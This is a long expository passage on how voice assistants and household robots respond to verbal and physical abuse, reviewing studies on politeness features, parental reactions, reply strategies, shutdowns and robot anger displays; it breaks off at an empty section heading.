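Amazon and Google responded to parents' worries about children's manners with features that reward politeness. Amazon describes its feature, Magic Word, as "positive reinforcement" for children who say "please". In an example from GeekWire, Alexa tells a child that the capital of Nebraska is Lincoln and adds, "By the way, thanks for asking so nicely." Alexa still answers children who don't say "please", but doesn't thank them.

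Parents had asked for a way to teach etiquette, according to the Daily Herald article *Amazon's Alexa will soon be teaching your child manners*. After consulting child development experts, Amazon chose to have Alexa praise children for saying "please" rather than require the word before answering.

Google's politeness feature, Pretty Please, often thanks users who say "please" or "thank you". Google intended it for adults as well as children. Inverse reported that it does not reprimand users for omitting "please" or even for insulting the assistant.

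Neither company has shown that its feature makes children more polite to people. A child could easily learn to say "please" only to the speaker, to get the praise. The "bungo" experiment is somewhat encouraging, because children did take a word from a machine to their parents. But the word appealed to them partly because it was a private joke, which "please" is not. Hiniker and colleagues suggest that machines could introduce useful phrases, such as those for talking through a difficult emotion, and that parents could then build on them. This seems more promising than praise from a speaker alone, because the child would practise with a person.

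These features also do little about mistreatment. A robot that thanked a girl for saying "please" but ignored her father's insults in front of her would reward the person who was already polite.

### When parents step in

If a child attacks the robot, a parent may respond before the robot needs to. *Parental Responses to Aggressive Child Behavior towards Robots, Smart Speakers, and Tablets* (Naggita, Athiley and colleagues, 2022) studied this with 332 American parents of children aged 3 to 12. The parents watched a video of a 20-year-old actress playing an animal guessing game with a Nao robot, a smart speaker or a tablet, and imagined that she was their child.

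After several wrong guesses, the actress either gave up calmly or lost her temper. In the aggressive versions she cursed at the device, shook or slammed it, or did both. Parents rated their reactions from 1 to 5.

| Parent's reaction | After aggression | After calm behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Would be concerned | 4.15 | 3.02 |
| Would reprimand the child | 3.57 | 2.18 |
| Would take the device away | 3.42 | 1.98 |

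The type of device made no reliable difference to any of these reactions. Parents seemed to care more about how their child behaved than about which device she attacked. When Naggita and colleagues asked the concerned parents to explain, 29% mentioned a lack of patience or perseverance and 24% a lack of emotional control. About as many mentioned aggression or rudeness.

This appears to conflict with the stronger sympathy for a robot that Carlson and colleagues found, but their participants sat in the room with a machine that had been part of their group, while the parents watched a video. Many parents were also used to smart speakers, and they rated the speaker as no less humanlike than the robot. Feeling sorrier for a robot than for a laptop also need not change how people discipline a child.

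The parents were also predicting their own behaviour, and a tired parent who has seen the same tantrum every evening might do nothing. An adult actress slamming a speaker may look more alarming than a five-year-old doing it. The experiment doesn't cover households where a parent attacks the robot while a child watches.

### Growing up with a robot

A child who sees a robot mistreated at home probably learns more from it than Gong's volunteers did. She depends on the person she is watching, learns many of her other manners from them, and is still working out what the rules are. She may also see similar scenes hundreds of times, and her sympathy could fade, much as the discomfort of Rossmy and colleagues' participants faded when they punished a robot.

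On the other hand, a child who lives with a robot will see it charge its battery, freeze and need repairs, so she may come to understand what kind of thing it is better than adults who watch one for 35 seconds. She might learn that people in her house shout at the robot without concluding that they are allowed to shout at each other. The children who said "bungo" to a parent but not to a stranger could already make finer distinctions than the one between a robot and a person.

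Researchers could adapt the "bungo" experiment to test whether a robot's response to an insult affects whether children copy it. An adult would call a clumsy robot a mild, made-up insult in front of a child. The robot would carry on cheerfully for some children and object for others, and for a third group another adult would object. The researchers would then count how often each child used the insult on the robot, a parent and another child who made a mistake. A made-up insult would do little harm, and the child could not have learned it anywhere else. Comparing families would not settle the question, because a man who screams at his robot may well scream at his children too.

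### Responding in front of a child

A robot has more reason to respond to mistreatment when a child is watching than when its owner is alone. If the child would otherwise take the robot's silence to mean that the mistreatment is acceptable, even a brief objection gives her a reason to doubt that. An objection from another adult would probably influence her more, so the robot should not talk over a mother who is already telling her husband to stop.

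The robot should apply the same standard to everyone. If it corrects a girl for calling it stupid but accepts the same insult from her father, she may learn that people in charge are allowed to be rude.

The robot's wording matters because children repeat what they learn from machines. A sarcastic comeback could become a family joke by the end of the evening, so a plain sentence that parents would be happy for their child to use is safer.

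When the child attacks the robot and a parent is nearby, the robot can stop what it is doing and let the parent correct the child. Most parents can tell rough play from a tantrum better than the robot can, and they can explain why the behaviour matters. If the child's father is the attacker, a short, calm objection is less risky than a long lecture, which could humiliate him in front of her and make him angrier while she is still in the room.

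A robot's display of pain might increase a child's sympathy, but it could also frighten her. Gong recommends expressive eyes and emotive voices for service robots because they encourage empathy in bystanders. That advice suits hotels better than homes, because an upset hotel guest can leave, while a child has to keep living with the robot and the person who mistreated it.

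## What a machine can say back

When an owner insults a household robot, the company that built it has usually decided in advance how it will answer. Makers of voice assistants faced this decision first, and some of their early assistants thanked or flirted with people who harassed them. Researchers have since compared silence, jokes, sympathy, rebukes and changes of subject. Most of them asked people what they thought of a reply, which doesn't show whether it stops the abuse. In one large experiment that counted repeat offences, changing the subject halved them, and adding a mild rebuke made no measurable difference.

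### How voice assistants answered harassment

For Quartz's *We Tested Bots Like Siri and Alexa* (2017), a reporter made sexual remarks to Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa, Microsoft's Cortana and Google Home. She repeated each remark to see whether the assistants would become more defensive. Google Home mostly failed to understand her. The others usually evaded the remark, sometimes answered with thanks or flirtation, and rarely objected. Quartz's *Apple and Amazon are under fire for Siri and Alexa's responses* reports that Siri told her to stop only after she said "you're sexy" eight times in a row, and that no other assistant told her to stop.

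Siri's answer to being called a slut, "I'd blush if I could", became notorious. In December 2017, as the #MeToo movement spread, a petition asked Apple and Amazon to make their assistants push back. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* reports that more than 150,000 people signed it. The petition suggested the reply "That's not an okay thing to say to me", perhaps followed by statistics on sexual harassment.

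UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, used Siri's line as the title of a 2019 report on the gender gap in digital skills. *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour* (Winkle, Melsión and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the report's complaint that assistants with women's voices stay obliging however hostile the user is, and so risk spreading the idea that women are subservient and tolerate poor treatment. UNESCO recommended that companies program assistants to discourage gender-based insults and other abusive language.

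By then the companies had changed some of the replies. Amazon told Quartz that it had given Alexa a "disengagement mode" in spring 2017, with answers such as "I'm not going to respond to that." When UNESCO published its report, Siri was answering the same kind of insult with "I don't know how to respond to that." UNESCO still considered this submissive because the reply contained no objection.

Others went further. In 2022 the beauty brand Lux released an add-on that made Alexa and Google Assistant answer sexist insults with insults. In March 2024 Amazon's Italian branch and the charity ActionAid released one that explains why a remark is sexist and gives figures on the harm that verbal abuse does to women. People generally have to choose to use an add-on, so those who most need to hear the explanation probably won't.

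These stock replies are now mostly of historical interest. An assistant built on a large language model, like the one in NEO, composes a new answer each time, so a company can no longer fix a bad reply by rewriting one line. Anyone repeating Quartz's test would have to send each insult many times, in different conversations, and report how often the assistant objected, apologized or played along.

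An early experiment shows why filtering a model's training data may not be enough. In *#MeToo*, Cercas Curry and Rieser sent 35 prompts based on real users' remarks to 11 conversational systems, and to several sex chatbots for comparison. The commercial assistants mostly gave no reply, offered search results or said they didn't understand, although Siri usually scolded users who insulted it. Systems trained on conversation data sometimes flirted or swore back.

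One of these systems had learned only from Reddit exchanges without profanity, and it flirted too. In a larger test, *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (Cercas Curry and Rieser, 2019) found that people could interpret 44% of its replies as flirtatious. For example, when a user said he loved watching porn, it answered, "Please tell me more about that!" The reply contains no offensive words and would be fine if the user had mentioned gardening. Today's models are far more capable, but a company still has to test replies in context, not just search them for bad words.

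### How common the abuse is

*Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* points out that Apple, Amazon and Google keep their customers' conversations private, so outsiders cannot tell how often people insult assistants or whether they are joking. If such insults are rare, companies may be spending money on a problem that barely exists.

Some evidence comes from the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams build chatbots for Amazon's customers to talk to. Cercas Curry and Rieser estimated that 4% of 360,000 conversations included sexually explicit remarks by the user. *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) found offensive language in more than 10% of the conversations with one competing bot.

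Abuse is therefore common enough for a company to plan for it. But these people had started a conversation with a stranger's chatbot, and many were probably testing it. Someone who asks a robot to empty the dishwasher has less reason to proposition it, but more reason to swear at it if it breaks something.

### Six ways to answer

The main strategies are easiest to compare by example. Each example except silence is a line that an assistant has used or that researchers wrote for an experiment.

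- **Ignoring:** the robot says nothing and carries on with the dishes.
- **Joking:** asked to talk dirty, an assistant replies, "Dirt, grime."
- **Redirection:** "I'd rather not talk about that. So, who's your favorite musician?"
- **Empathy:** "I imagine you're frustrated, I am trying to help."
- **Rebuke:** "I don't think we should be talking about that."
- **Counterattack:** "No! You are an idiot."

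Designers can combine different responses to abuse. A robot could sympathize with its owner about a broken plate, object to being called a name, and then offer to sweep up.

### Which replies people approve of

In a 2019 study, Cercas Curry and Rieser collected 2,441 replies to sexual remarks and asked 472 people online to rate how acceptable each reply would be at work. The researchers then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

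| Type of reply | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Politely declining to answer | 0.480 |
| Saying nothing | 0.445 |
| Joking without encouraging the user | 0.429 |
| Scolding the user | 0.423 |
| Deliberately changing the subject | 0.414 |
| Flirting | 0.344 |
| Insulting the user back | 0.341 |

People clearly disliked flirtatious and insulting replies. Their ratings of the other replies differed much less. Politely declining scored only 0.057 higher than scolding, about a third of a standard deviation, so many individual raters must have preferred the scolding.

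Ratings also depended on the offence and the rater's age. Scolding scored 0.453 after sexualized insults but 0.404 after questions about the assistant's gender or sexuality. Raters aged 45 and over gave jokes an average of 0.308, while younger groups gave them about 0.44. A joke may therefore amuse a younger member of the household but annoy an older one who also hears it.

These ratings have two weaknesses as a guide for home robots. A reply that suits an office may sound cold from a machine that someone lives with. Cercas Curry and Rieser also removed raters who usually gave high scores to the sex chatbots' replies, which was a sensible way to catch careless or malicious raters. But this probably also removed some of the people most likely to harass an assistant, leaving the views of fairly well-behaved people on what a machine should say to someone else.

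### Guilt, shame and anger

Hyojin Chin and Mun Yong Yi studied how an assistant's reply affects the person abusing it. In experiments published in 2019 and, with Lebogang Molefi, in 2020, participants verbally abused three assistants in turn. One avoided the insult, one responded with empathy and one counterattacked. After each conversation, participants reported how guilty, ashamed and angry they felt. The researchers asked about guilt and shame because these feelings may lead people to change their behaviour.

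The empathetic assistant made participants feel more guilt and less anger, and they considered it the most capable. They thought the avoidant assistant was the least appropriate and least competent, although most commercial assistants used avoidance. Opinions of the counterattacking assistant were mixed.

Cercas Curry and Rieser object to the 2019 experiment because the researchers told participants to be abusive. They add that another team's pilot with a similar design produced unnatural conversations. Someone who insults a machine on request may feel guilty because he didn't want to do it. Guilt may also not stop people from being abusive, just as compassion didn't stop Bartneck and Hu's participants from giving a robot the strongest shock.

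Winkle, Jackson and colleagues report in *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse* that the empathetic replies nearly always included an apology. The assistant said it felt terrible and was sorry for messing up. The experiments therefore cannot show whether sympathy or apology produced the guilt. This matters in a home, where a robot has something to apologize for if it drops a plate but not if its owner orders it to call itself stupid.

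### Counting repeat offences

Li and colleagues tested replies on people who had chosen to be offensive. Over three months in 2020, when their Alexa Prize chatbot detected an offensive remark, it selected a reply strategy and used it for the rest of the conversation. The researchers then counted the conversations in which the user made another offensive remark.

| Reply | Conversations | User offended again |
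|---|---|---|
| Asked why the user said it | 1,755 | 95% |
| Declined to discuss it | 1,724 | 92% |
| Rebuked the user, then changed the subject | 1,859 | 47% |
| Declined, then changed the subject | 1,759 | 47% |
| Empathized, then changed the subject | 1,814 | 43% |
| Declined using the user's name, then changed the subject | 860 | 41% |

Changing the subject accounted for nearly all of the effect. When the bot only said that it would rather not talk about something, users almost always repeated the offence on their next turn, and most of the rest left. When the bot also changed the subject, users who didn't offend again talked for about 13 more turns on average. Although users then had far more chances to offend again, they did so half as often, probably because the bot had given them an easy question to answer.

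Asking "Why did you say that?" did slightly worse than declining. The question invited people to repeat the abuse, although Li and colleagues had hoped it would make them reflect. A parent can ask a child this question and wait for an honest answer, but a chatbot has no such authority over an anonymous adult.

Rebuking users before changing the subject had almost the same result as politely declining first. The difference was half a percentage point, and with samples this large, the true difference is unlikely to be more than about four points either way. The mild rebuke did not provoke more abuse, which is useful in a home where a child is listening.

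*Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* warns that assertive assistants could backfire. People who feel that someone is trying to control them may do the forbidden thing to assert their freedom, which psychologists call reactance. The article cites research in which Chinese students reacted badly to overtly positive portrayals of women, but that is quite different from arguing with a smart speaker. Users of the Alexa Prize bot showed no sign of reactance to a rebuke of two short sentences. A lecture with statistics might still provoke it, and so might any rebuke that an owner has heard many times.

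The smaller differences are less certain. Empathy reduced repeat offences by 3.5 points compared with declining, but this could be chance because the researchers made several comparisons. Adding the user's name to a change of subject reduced repeat offences by six points, and the name itself seems to have helped. People who give a chatbot their name may be friendlier to begin with, but those who did so offended again about as often as everyone else when the bot declined without changing the subject.

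Using the user's name doesn't help with every reply. An earlier chatbot, described in *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), got more repeat offences when it used people's names while asking why they had said something offensive. Its designers suspected that people felt they had to defend themselves. In the larger experiment by Li and colleagues, adding the name to that question made almost no difference, and 95% of users offended again either way.

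The experiment is a limited guide to how owners would behave. It followed people for only one conversation, so it did not measure whether anyone was more polite the next day. More than half of the offensive remarks were sexual, and the users had no relationship with the bot. The competition's rules prevented the researchers from testing jokes or telling users that their conversations were not private.

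An owner shouting about a broken plate would probably take a question about his favourite musician as mockery. It would suit him better if the robot admitted the mistake and offered to sweep up. The chatbot in *Neural Generation Meets Real People* made a similar distinction by apologizing when a remark was more critical than offensive. Nobody has tested whether this kind of reply works on an angry owner, but it at least gives him what he wants.

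Li and colleagues are uneasy about redirection. If a machine with a woman's voice smoothly changes the subject whenever someone harasses it, users may conclude that harassment goes unnoticed. Redirection may therefore set a poor example for anyone listening, even though it is the best way to keep a conversation clean. This is another reason for the machine to object briefly before changing the subject.

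### Robots that argue back

To study what onlookers think, Winkle and colleagues showed 311 Swedish pupils aged 10 to 15 a video of Sara, a robot head with a woman's face and voice, encouraging two students to study robotics. Sara said it would especially like to work with girls. A male student then insulted it, and in the version for older pupils he added that girls should be in the kitchen.

The robot gave one of three answers. It said "I won't respond to that" (one of Siri's replies to insults in late 2020), argued that teams with both men and women make better robots, or called him an idiot and said it wouldn't want to work with him anyway.

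Girls found the robot most credible when it argued and least credible when it declined to respond. The answer made no difference to how credible boys found it. But girls who saw the robot call the student an idiot became less interested in learning about robotics. Their average interest fell from 2.42 to 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 4. Winkle and colleagues suggest that these girls may have seen the robot as an authority figure insulting someone like them. A daughter who hears the family robot call her father an idiot could easily side with him.

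After watching the robot argue, boys agreed slightly less that girls find computing harder (1.41, down from 1.66). *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* cites this as a sign that robots could reduce prejudice. The drop was statistically significant (p = 0.023), but it is weak evidence because the researchers made many such comparisons and one of them could easily reach significance by chance. Winkle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 225 adults at universities in the United States, Sweden and Japan and found no meaningful change in prejudice.

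The adults found the robot more credible when it gave a reason than when it declined to respond. The evidence was inconclusive for the counterattack. The researchers also asked the adults to choose which of four responses the robot should have given.

In all three countries, the most popular choice was empathy without an apology. Support ranged from about 43% of Japanese men to 82% of American women. No woman in Sweden or the United States chose an apology, but about 24% of Japanese women did. Counterattack came second in Sweden and the United States and last in Japan. A company that sells the same robot in several countries may therefore need to vary the robot's replies. Participants weren't offered a reasoned argument as an option, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have preferred one to empathy.

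Some participants thought about the other people in the room. A few Swedish women worried that a hostile answer could make women there uncomfortable if the argument escalated, and one American woman wanted the robot to make sure the female student felt supported. Mott (2024), in *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts*, found similar concerns when people judged a robot's response to sexist language. People disapproved of responses that blamed the wrong person, harmed bystanders or missed a chance to teach.

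These findings suggest that onlookers respect a robot that gives a reason. They don't show that the reason changes the offender's behaviour, because the offender in the videos was an actor.

### A robot that told people to stop

In *Too good to be true*, Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) saw how real offenders responded to a robot's objections, although they had set out to study something else. They put a 58-centimetre Nao robot on a table at a New Zealand university, where it offered cookies to passersby. A researcher controlled it from a few metres away.

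Twenty-one people took cookies before the robot offered them any, and nine touched it without being invited. Eight of those nine repeatedly pressed its power button. The robot told them "Do not touch me" or "Do not take a cookie without my permission." Two people quickly walked away. Most of the others were amused and touched it more, until the researchers had to intervene. When a man offered the cookies, nobody stole from him or touched him this way.

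Lebrun and colleagues suggest that the robot's protests may have rewarded people by making them laugh. They didn't compare the protests with silence, so their observations can't confirm this. People who press a strange robot's power button may well keep pressing it whatever the robot says. A small robot on a table also looks less imposing than one the height of an adult.

Even so, the incident weakens the idea that a short, unvarying reply will bore people into stopping. Most people found the Nao's replies funny even though they were short and fixed. The replies were also commands that the robot could not enforce, and they gave people nothing else to do. The robot could have offered a cookie properly or asked a question, which would have been closer to the redirection that worked for Li and colleagues.

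### The gender of the voice

A robot's voice can affect both the abuse it receives and what its answer means. Li and colleagues suspect that Alexa's default female voice partly explains why so many of the offensive remarks were sexual. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025) describes a robot with a female-sounding voice that answered visitors' questions in a cathedral. When a group kept straying from the subject, the robot ended the conversation, and one member called it "a whore".

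Neither case shows that a woman's voice attracts more abuse overall. A man's voice might draw fewer sexual remarks but more threats. A company could find out by randomly assigning voices to new robots and counting each kind of abuse, if customers agreed to the random assignment and the counting.

People can also react differently to the same answer depending on the robot's voice. Winkle and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found it more acceptable for a male robot to reject a command than for a female one. A robot with a woman's voice may therefore annoy some owners more when it objects. But if it apologizes for a sexist insult, it conforms to the stereotype that UNESCO criticized.

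Companies have tried to avoid the problem by making their assistants less female. Under Amazon's guidelines, Alexa has no gender, and in 2021 Apple stopped giving Siri a woman's voice by default. This may help less with a humanoid, because people tend to assign a gender to robots even with few cues. Letting owners choose the voice respects their preferences, but it also lets an owner who wants to humiliate a female servant choose a woman's voice.

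### Recognizing an insult

A robot can only respond suitably to abuse if it recognizes it. Li and colleagues built their detector from the 500 most common offensive remarks in their data. When it flagged a remark, it was right 91.7% of the time, but it caught only 64.4% of the offensive remarks. To count repeat offences, they used a broader filter that flagged any remark containing an offensive phrase. It caught every offensive remark in their check, but more than one in six of the remarks it flagged were inoffensive.

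Word lists fail in predictable ways. "Brilliant work, genius", said over a broken plate, is an insult that contains no offensive word. A gay man may jokingly use a slur about himself that would be abusive from someone else. A girl who tells the robot what a boy called her at school is quoting an insult because she wants comfort, and the robot fails her if it rebukes her or asks about her favourite musician.

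A large language model can handle many of these cases better because it can consider the whole conversation. But it still has to guess whether a couple who call each other idiots are flirting or fighting, and the robot's microphones may pick up dialogue from a film.

False alarms will be a bigger problem in most homes than they were for the chatbot, because abuse will be rarer. Suppose a family makes 300 remarks to its robot each day, one remark a week is abusive, and the detector wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless ones. The robot would treat about 21 harmless remarks as abuse for every real insult. If it answered each one with a lecture on verbal abuse, the family would soon switch the feature off.

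The robot's first answer should therefore do little harm when the detector is wrong. "Did I get something wrong?" works after an insult, a sarcastic complaint or a misheard joke. The robot can save a rebuke for clear or repeated abuse.

### Which replies change behaviour

Redirection has the best evidence for reducing further abuse, at least within a single conversation with a chatbot. Using the person's name probably makes it a little more effective, and empathy may too. Declining to talk about the offence without changing the subject did almost nothing to stop real users.

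The behavioural evidence for rebukes is less encouraging. A mild rebuke made no difference when followed by a change of subject, and the Nao's commands stopped few people. A company can still justify a short rebuke as a message to onlookers, but it has no good grounds for telling customers that the rebuke will reform anyone.

The evidence on silence, jokes, reasoned arguments and counterattacks consists of ratings, preferences and reported feelings. Counterattack is the easiest to reject, since raters disliked it and it could make an angry man angrier in front of his family. Reasoned arguments are worth testing properly because onlookers respect them. Silence is too, since it is the simplest response and none of these experiments measured whether people abuse a robot less when it just carries on working.

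## Moving away, shutting down and showing emotion

Besides talking back, a household robot can leave the room, stop moving, hang its head, shout or cry out. Researchers have tested most of these responses with real robots, usually with children who blocked or hit the robot or with adults who watched someone else do it. The best-supported response to a child who is playing too roughly is a short pause. Moving away has worked in a shopping mall, where other adults were around. Displays of pain and anger change some people's behavior, but they can also frighten or mislead.

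### Escape

Brščić and colleagues studied Robovie 2, a robot that patrolled a mall in Osaka. When someone blocked its path, it asked the person to step aside, and if that failed, it moved in the opposite direction. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, unsupervised groups of children blocked it on purpose, and some became violent.

The team then built a statistical model of when abuse happens. Most of it happened when children were in groups with no adults nearby. The model estimates the risk from how long an interaction has lasted, how crowded the area is, and whether the people nearby are taller or shorter than 1.4 metres, a rough substitute for age. When the risk is high, the robot moves toward a taller person or a busier area, ideally before anyone has touched it.

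Moving toward adults lowered the number of abuse cases, as Nishiwaki and colleagues note, but the robot had to interrupt its task each time. A mall robot that stays next to a security guard is safe but can't patrol much. The strategy also relied on the adults to deter abuse once the robot reached them.

In a house, the same rule could send the robot to the person who is hitting it. When the man in the example kicks his robot in front of his daughter, the rule would treat the girl as the danger because she is short. Going to another adult in the house isn't much better, because the man might follow. An empty room is a better destination.

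The robot also can't rely on escaping. NEO walks only about as fast as an adult, and a chase past a staircase is dangerous for everyone. Some people would also enjoy the chase. Jason Choi, an engineer at the South Korean company Naver Labs, says a robot that reacts to abuse by warning people or escaping tends to excite their curiosity and encourage more abuse. The result from the mall is consistent with this, because that robot tried to leave before the abuse began and went to people who could stop it.

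### Hiding, and how long to hide

Choi and his colleagues built a robot tortoise called Shelly, which hides instead of running away. Five to seven children can play with it at once. It has coloured lights and touch sensors in its shell, and a head and four limbs that wiggle. If a child hits, kicks or lifts it, Shelly pulls its head and limbs inside, turns off its lights and stops playing.

IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn That Robot Abuse Is a Bad Thing* reports that the effect of hiding depended on how long it lasted. Children abused Shelly, the robotic tortoise, significantly less when it hid for 14 seconds than when it didn't hide at all. When the researchers shortened this to 7 seconds, abuse increased because children treated the hiding as a reward. At 28 seconds, they got bored and left.

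The 14-second pause is specific to this toy and these children. A designer of another robot would have to find a pause long enough that causing it stops being fun, but short enough that the child doesn't lose patience.

*Designing Shelly, a Robot Capable of Assessing and Restraining Children's Robot Abusing Behaviors* (Ku, Choi and colleagues, 2018) describes the function of the robot tortoise's retreat into its shell as suspending all interaction for a period. Other robots could do this in ways that suit their own form. The penalty is that the game stops for everyone playing. Choi observed that children who wanted to carry on complained to whoever had hit Shelly. Some children who had met Shelly on an earlier visit told newcomers that it was a tortoise "you shouldn't hit but pet", so at least part of the lesson lasted between visits. Children aged two to four often hit Shelly, not understanding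 that this was wrong until their parents told them.

Two siblings at home could restrain each other in the same way, provided the robot is doing something they both enjoy. If a child slaps the robot while it is folding laundry, the child loses nothing when it pauses, and the parents have to finish the laundry. Choi suggests that a service robot could normally greet people warmly but stop when someone abuses it. A household robot could similarly stop chatting with the child while it keeps folding. Nishiwaki and colleagues cite research suggesting that "love-withdrawal", a parenting technique, might also reduce children's abuse of a robot. The break in conversation would have to be brief, since a robot that ignored a child all evening would teach her a nasty way to treat people.

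Shelly's success is less relevant to an adult who is angry about a broken plate, because he isn't playing and the robot has no game to stop. If the robot stops moving for a few seconds, he might calm down, or he might see the pause as another fault.

### Shutting down in front of onlookers

A pause also affects bystanders. Tan and colleagues tested this with Cozmo, a small toy robot that can express emotions but doesn't speak. Each of their 48 participants sat next to an actor pretending to be another participant, and both tried to learn Braille from a tablet while the experimenter waited outside. When the actor made mistakes, he insulted Cozmo. He did this four times in one round and four more times in the next, while lifting it, pushing its head down, shaking it and knocking it over.

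The robot responded in one of three ways: it ignored the abuse; it looked sad and then shut down for 15 seconds with its head lowered and its face blank; or it acted sad during the first round and angry during the second. The system that detected abuse from sudden acceleration, displaced parts and curse words gave these responses priority over anything else the robot was doing. A list of curse words would presumably have missed "stop looking" and "ugh", two of the actor's first four remarks.

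Shutting down made the same insults seem worse. Participants rated the verbal mistreatment at 6.63 out of 7 when the robot shut down, compared with 5.13 when it showed emotion and 5.06 when it did nothing. They also reported more distress after a shutdown than after an emotional response (5.71 compared with 4.46). Ratings of the physical mistreatment did not differ significantly.

However, the type of response made no significant difference to whether people intervened. After the actor knocked the robot over, 45 of the 48 participants set it upright, though seven of them waited until he had left the room. With so many people helping anyway, a shutdown could hardly have increased the number. It could have had a larger effect on how many people spoke up, because only 27 participants said anything to discourage the actor. Most of their remarks were indirect, such as asking whether the robot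 really bothered him that much, and nobody explicitly told him to stop.

People who intervened often had practical reasons. Some felt sorry for the robot, but others wanted it to work, liked things orderly or worried about paying for repairs. Five people said they had acted because the robot was annoying, and all five had seen the emotional version, which kept making angry noises. Tan and colleagues suggest that an angry robot may also have looked able to defend itself. Several people who said they had not intervened felt it wasn't their place to tell someone how to treat an object. Guests in the owner's kitchen would probably feel this even more strongly.

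These results are a reason for caution when a child is in the room. A robot that goes limp while a father mistreats it may upset his daughter more without prompting anyone to stop him. If it did prompt her to intervene, she might step between him and the robot. Tan and colleagues point out that their participants were in no danger from the actor, but a child at home can't assume she is safe.

### When other robots react

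Joe Connolly and colleagues at Yale tested whether robots could persuade people to help another robot that was being abused. IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?* describes how a participant, an actor and three Cozmo robots built structures from wooden blocks. One robot, marked in yellow, sometimes made mistakes. The actor called it stupid, pushed its head down, shook it and threw it across the table. The robot looked sad and shut down for ten seconds each time.

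Participants who saw the other two Cozmos turn towards the yellow robot and look sad were more likely to intervene than those who saw them do nothing. Some intervened directly, unlike Tan and colleagues' participants. Yale Daily News reports that some told the actor to stop, while others changed the task to keep the robot from doing anything that could get it mistreated again.

The sad robots did not make people feel more empathy or rate the treatment as more abusive, so it is unclear why they helped. The researchers suggest that participants may have taken the other robots' indifference as the norm for the group, or may have felt empathy without noticing it. A simpler possible explanation is that one of the researchers pointed out aloud that the robots looked sad, and participants may have taken this as a sign that someone else in the room thought the treatment was wrong, or at least worth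 noticing.

Few homes will have three humanoids. A company could make a smart speaker or a robot vacuum react when someone hits the humanoid, but an owner would probably unplug the devices if several of them signaled disapproval.

Marynel Vázquez, who leads the Yale group, recommends that a mistreated robot in a public place express sadness and shut down for a few seconds. She also describes a pilot session in which the yellow robot accidentally destroyed something that the participant and the actor had built. After watching the actor abuse it, the participant mildly mistreated a robot too. If a household robot has just broken the family's plates, onlookers may therefore side with the owner.

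### Anger

Robots could also respond with anger. Nishiwaki and colleagues were partly inspired by an older report that boys who were rough with a robot became less rough when it looked angry, while other emotional displays tended to make their behavior worse. This contradicts Vázquez's advice, though she was mainly thinking about onlookers, and the older report was about the children who hit the robot.

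To find out what an angry robot should look like, Nishiwaki and colleagues showed videos of robot abuse to ten members of their laboratory and asked how they would react in the robot's place. The answers fell into three types, which the team called furious, quiet and scolding anger. Other colleagues acted out the three types, and the researchers adapted their gestures and phrases for a Robovie-II robot.

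They didn't want the robot to switch abruptly from calm to rage, so they gave it a counter, η, that runs from 0 to 100. While someone blocks the robot, the counter rises by 2 points a second. While nobody does, it falls by 0.5 points a second. After t seconds, then:

- η becomes min(100, η + 2t) if someone has been blocking the robot.
- η becomes max(0, η − 0.5t) if nobody has.

Below 65 the robot stays polite. It shows mild anger from 65 and strong anger from 95.

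If a child keeps blocking a calm robot, mild anger starts after 65 / 2 = 32.5 seconds and strong anger after 95 / 2 = 47.5 seconds, and the counter reaches its maximum of 100 after 50 seconds. When the child then steps aside, the robot stops looking angry after about 70 seconds, but the counter takes 100 / 0.5 = 200 seconds to return to zero. If the child comes back after 90 seconds, the robot seems calm but gets angry again after only 5 seconds of blocking, because the counter is still at 55. Nishiwaki and colleagues chose the numbers by hand to resemble human anger, and people hold grudges in much the same way.

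Because the counter measures only whether someone is in the way, a household robot using it would get angry at people who had done nothing wrong. If a person blocks the robot for a fraction p of the time, the counter rises overall when 2p is greater than 0.5(1 − p), which happens when p is greater than 0.2. Someone cooking in a narrow kitchen might be in the robot's path for three seconds out of every ten, and the robot would become mildly angry with her after about four minutes and furious after six.

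Twenty-three children aged 7 to 9 took part in the experiment. Each child spent four six-minute breaks between sets of arithmetic problems in a room with the robot. The robot wore a different hat and name tag each time to make it seem like a different robot. A student showed the child how to block the robot, then sat in the corner and interacted further only to encourage children who had stopped playing with it.

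| Robot's manner | What it did when blocked | Children who called it scary | Obstructions, compared with the calm robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Repeated simple requests to move | 0 | 4.65 per child |
| Furious | Turned from side to side, swung its arm and spoke louder, faster and higher | 9 | Fell to 2.91 |
| Quiet | Looked down, shook a fist and spoke in a lower voice | 5 | No significant difference |
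| Scolding | Pointed at the child and lectured | 7 | No significant difference |

The robot's display of furious anger reduced the number of obstructions by 37%. It didn't significantly reduce the total time children spent blocking the robot, partly because a few children weren't deterred by anything the robot did and blocked it for very long periods.

The experiment found a significant difference only between the furious robot and the calm one. This doesn't show that shouting works and scolding doesn't, because the furious and scolding robots didn't differ significantly from each other, and with 23 children the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of scolding.

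Nishiwaki and colleagues suspect that the furious robot worked because it was scary, though they did not measure this directly. Almost as many children called the scolding robot scary, so fear may not be the whole explanation. More than half of the children also said they found the robots' behaviour interesting or funny. One said being told off was "a little amusing". Many discovered that they could follow closely behind or beside the robot without triggering its angry response, since it reacted only to people in front of it.

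The children were also copying what a student had just shown them, and standing in front of a robot is much milder than kicking it. The experiment offers no evidence about adults. Someone who is already furious with his own robot seems more likely to escalate than to retreat if it shouts "Get out of the way, now!" at him. The robot's swinging arm would also be a hazard, especially if the robot were as tall as NEO.

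Nishiwaki and colleagues recommend that a robot become angry more slowly than theirs did, and only after someone has persistently ignored polite requests and other strategies have failed. They also ask who would be responsible if an angry robot frightened a child too much. In a home, the responsibility would presumably lie with the company that programmed the robot, or a parent who had switched the feature on.

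### Pleas and cries of pain

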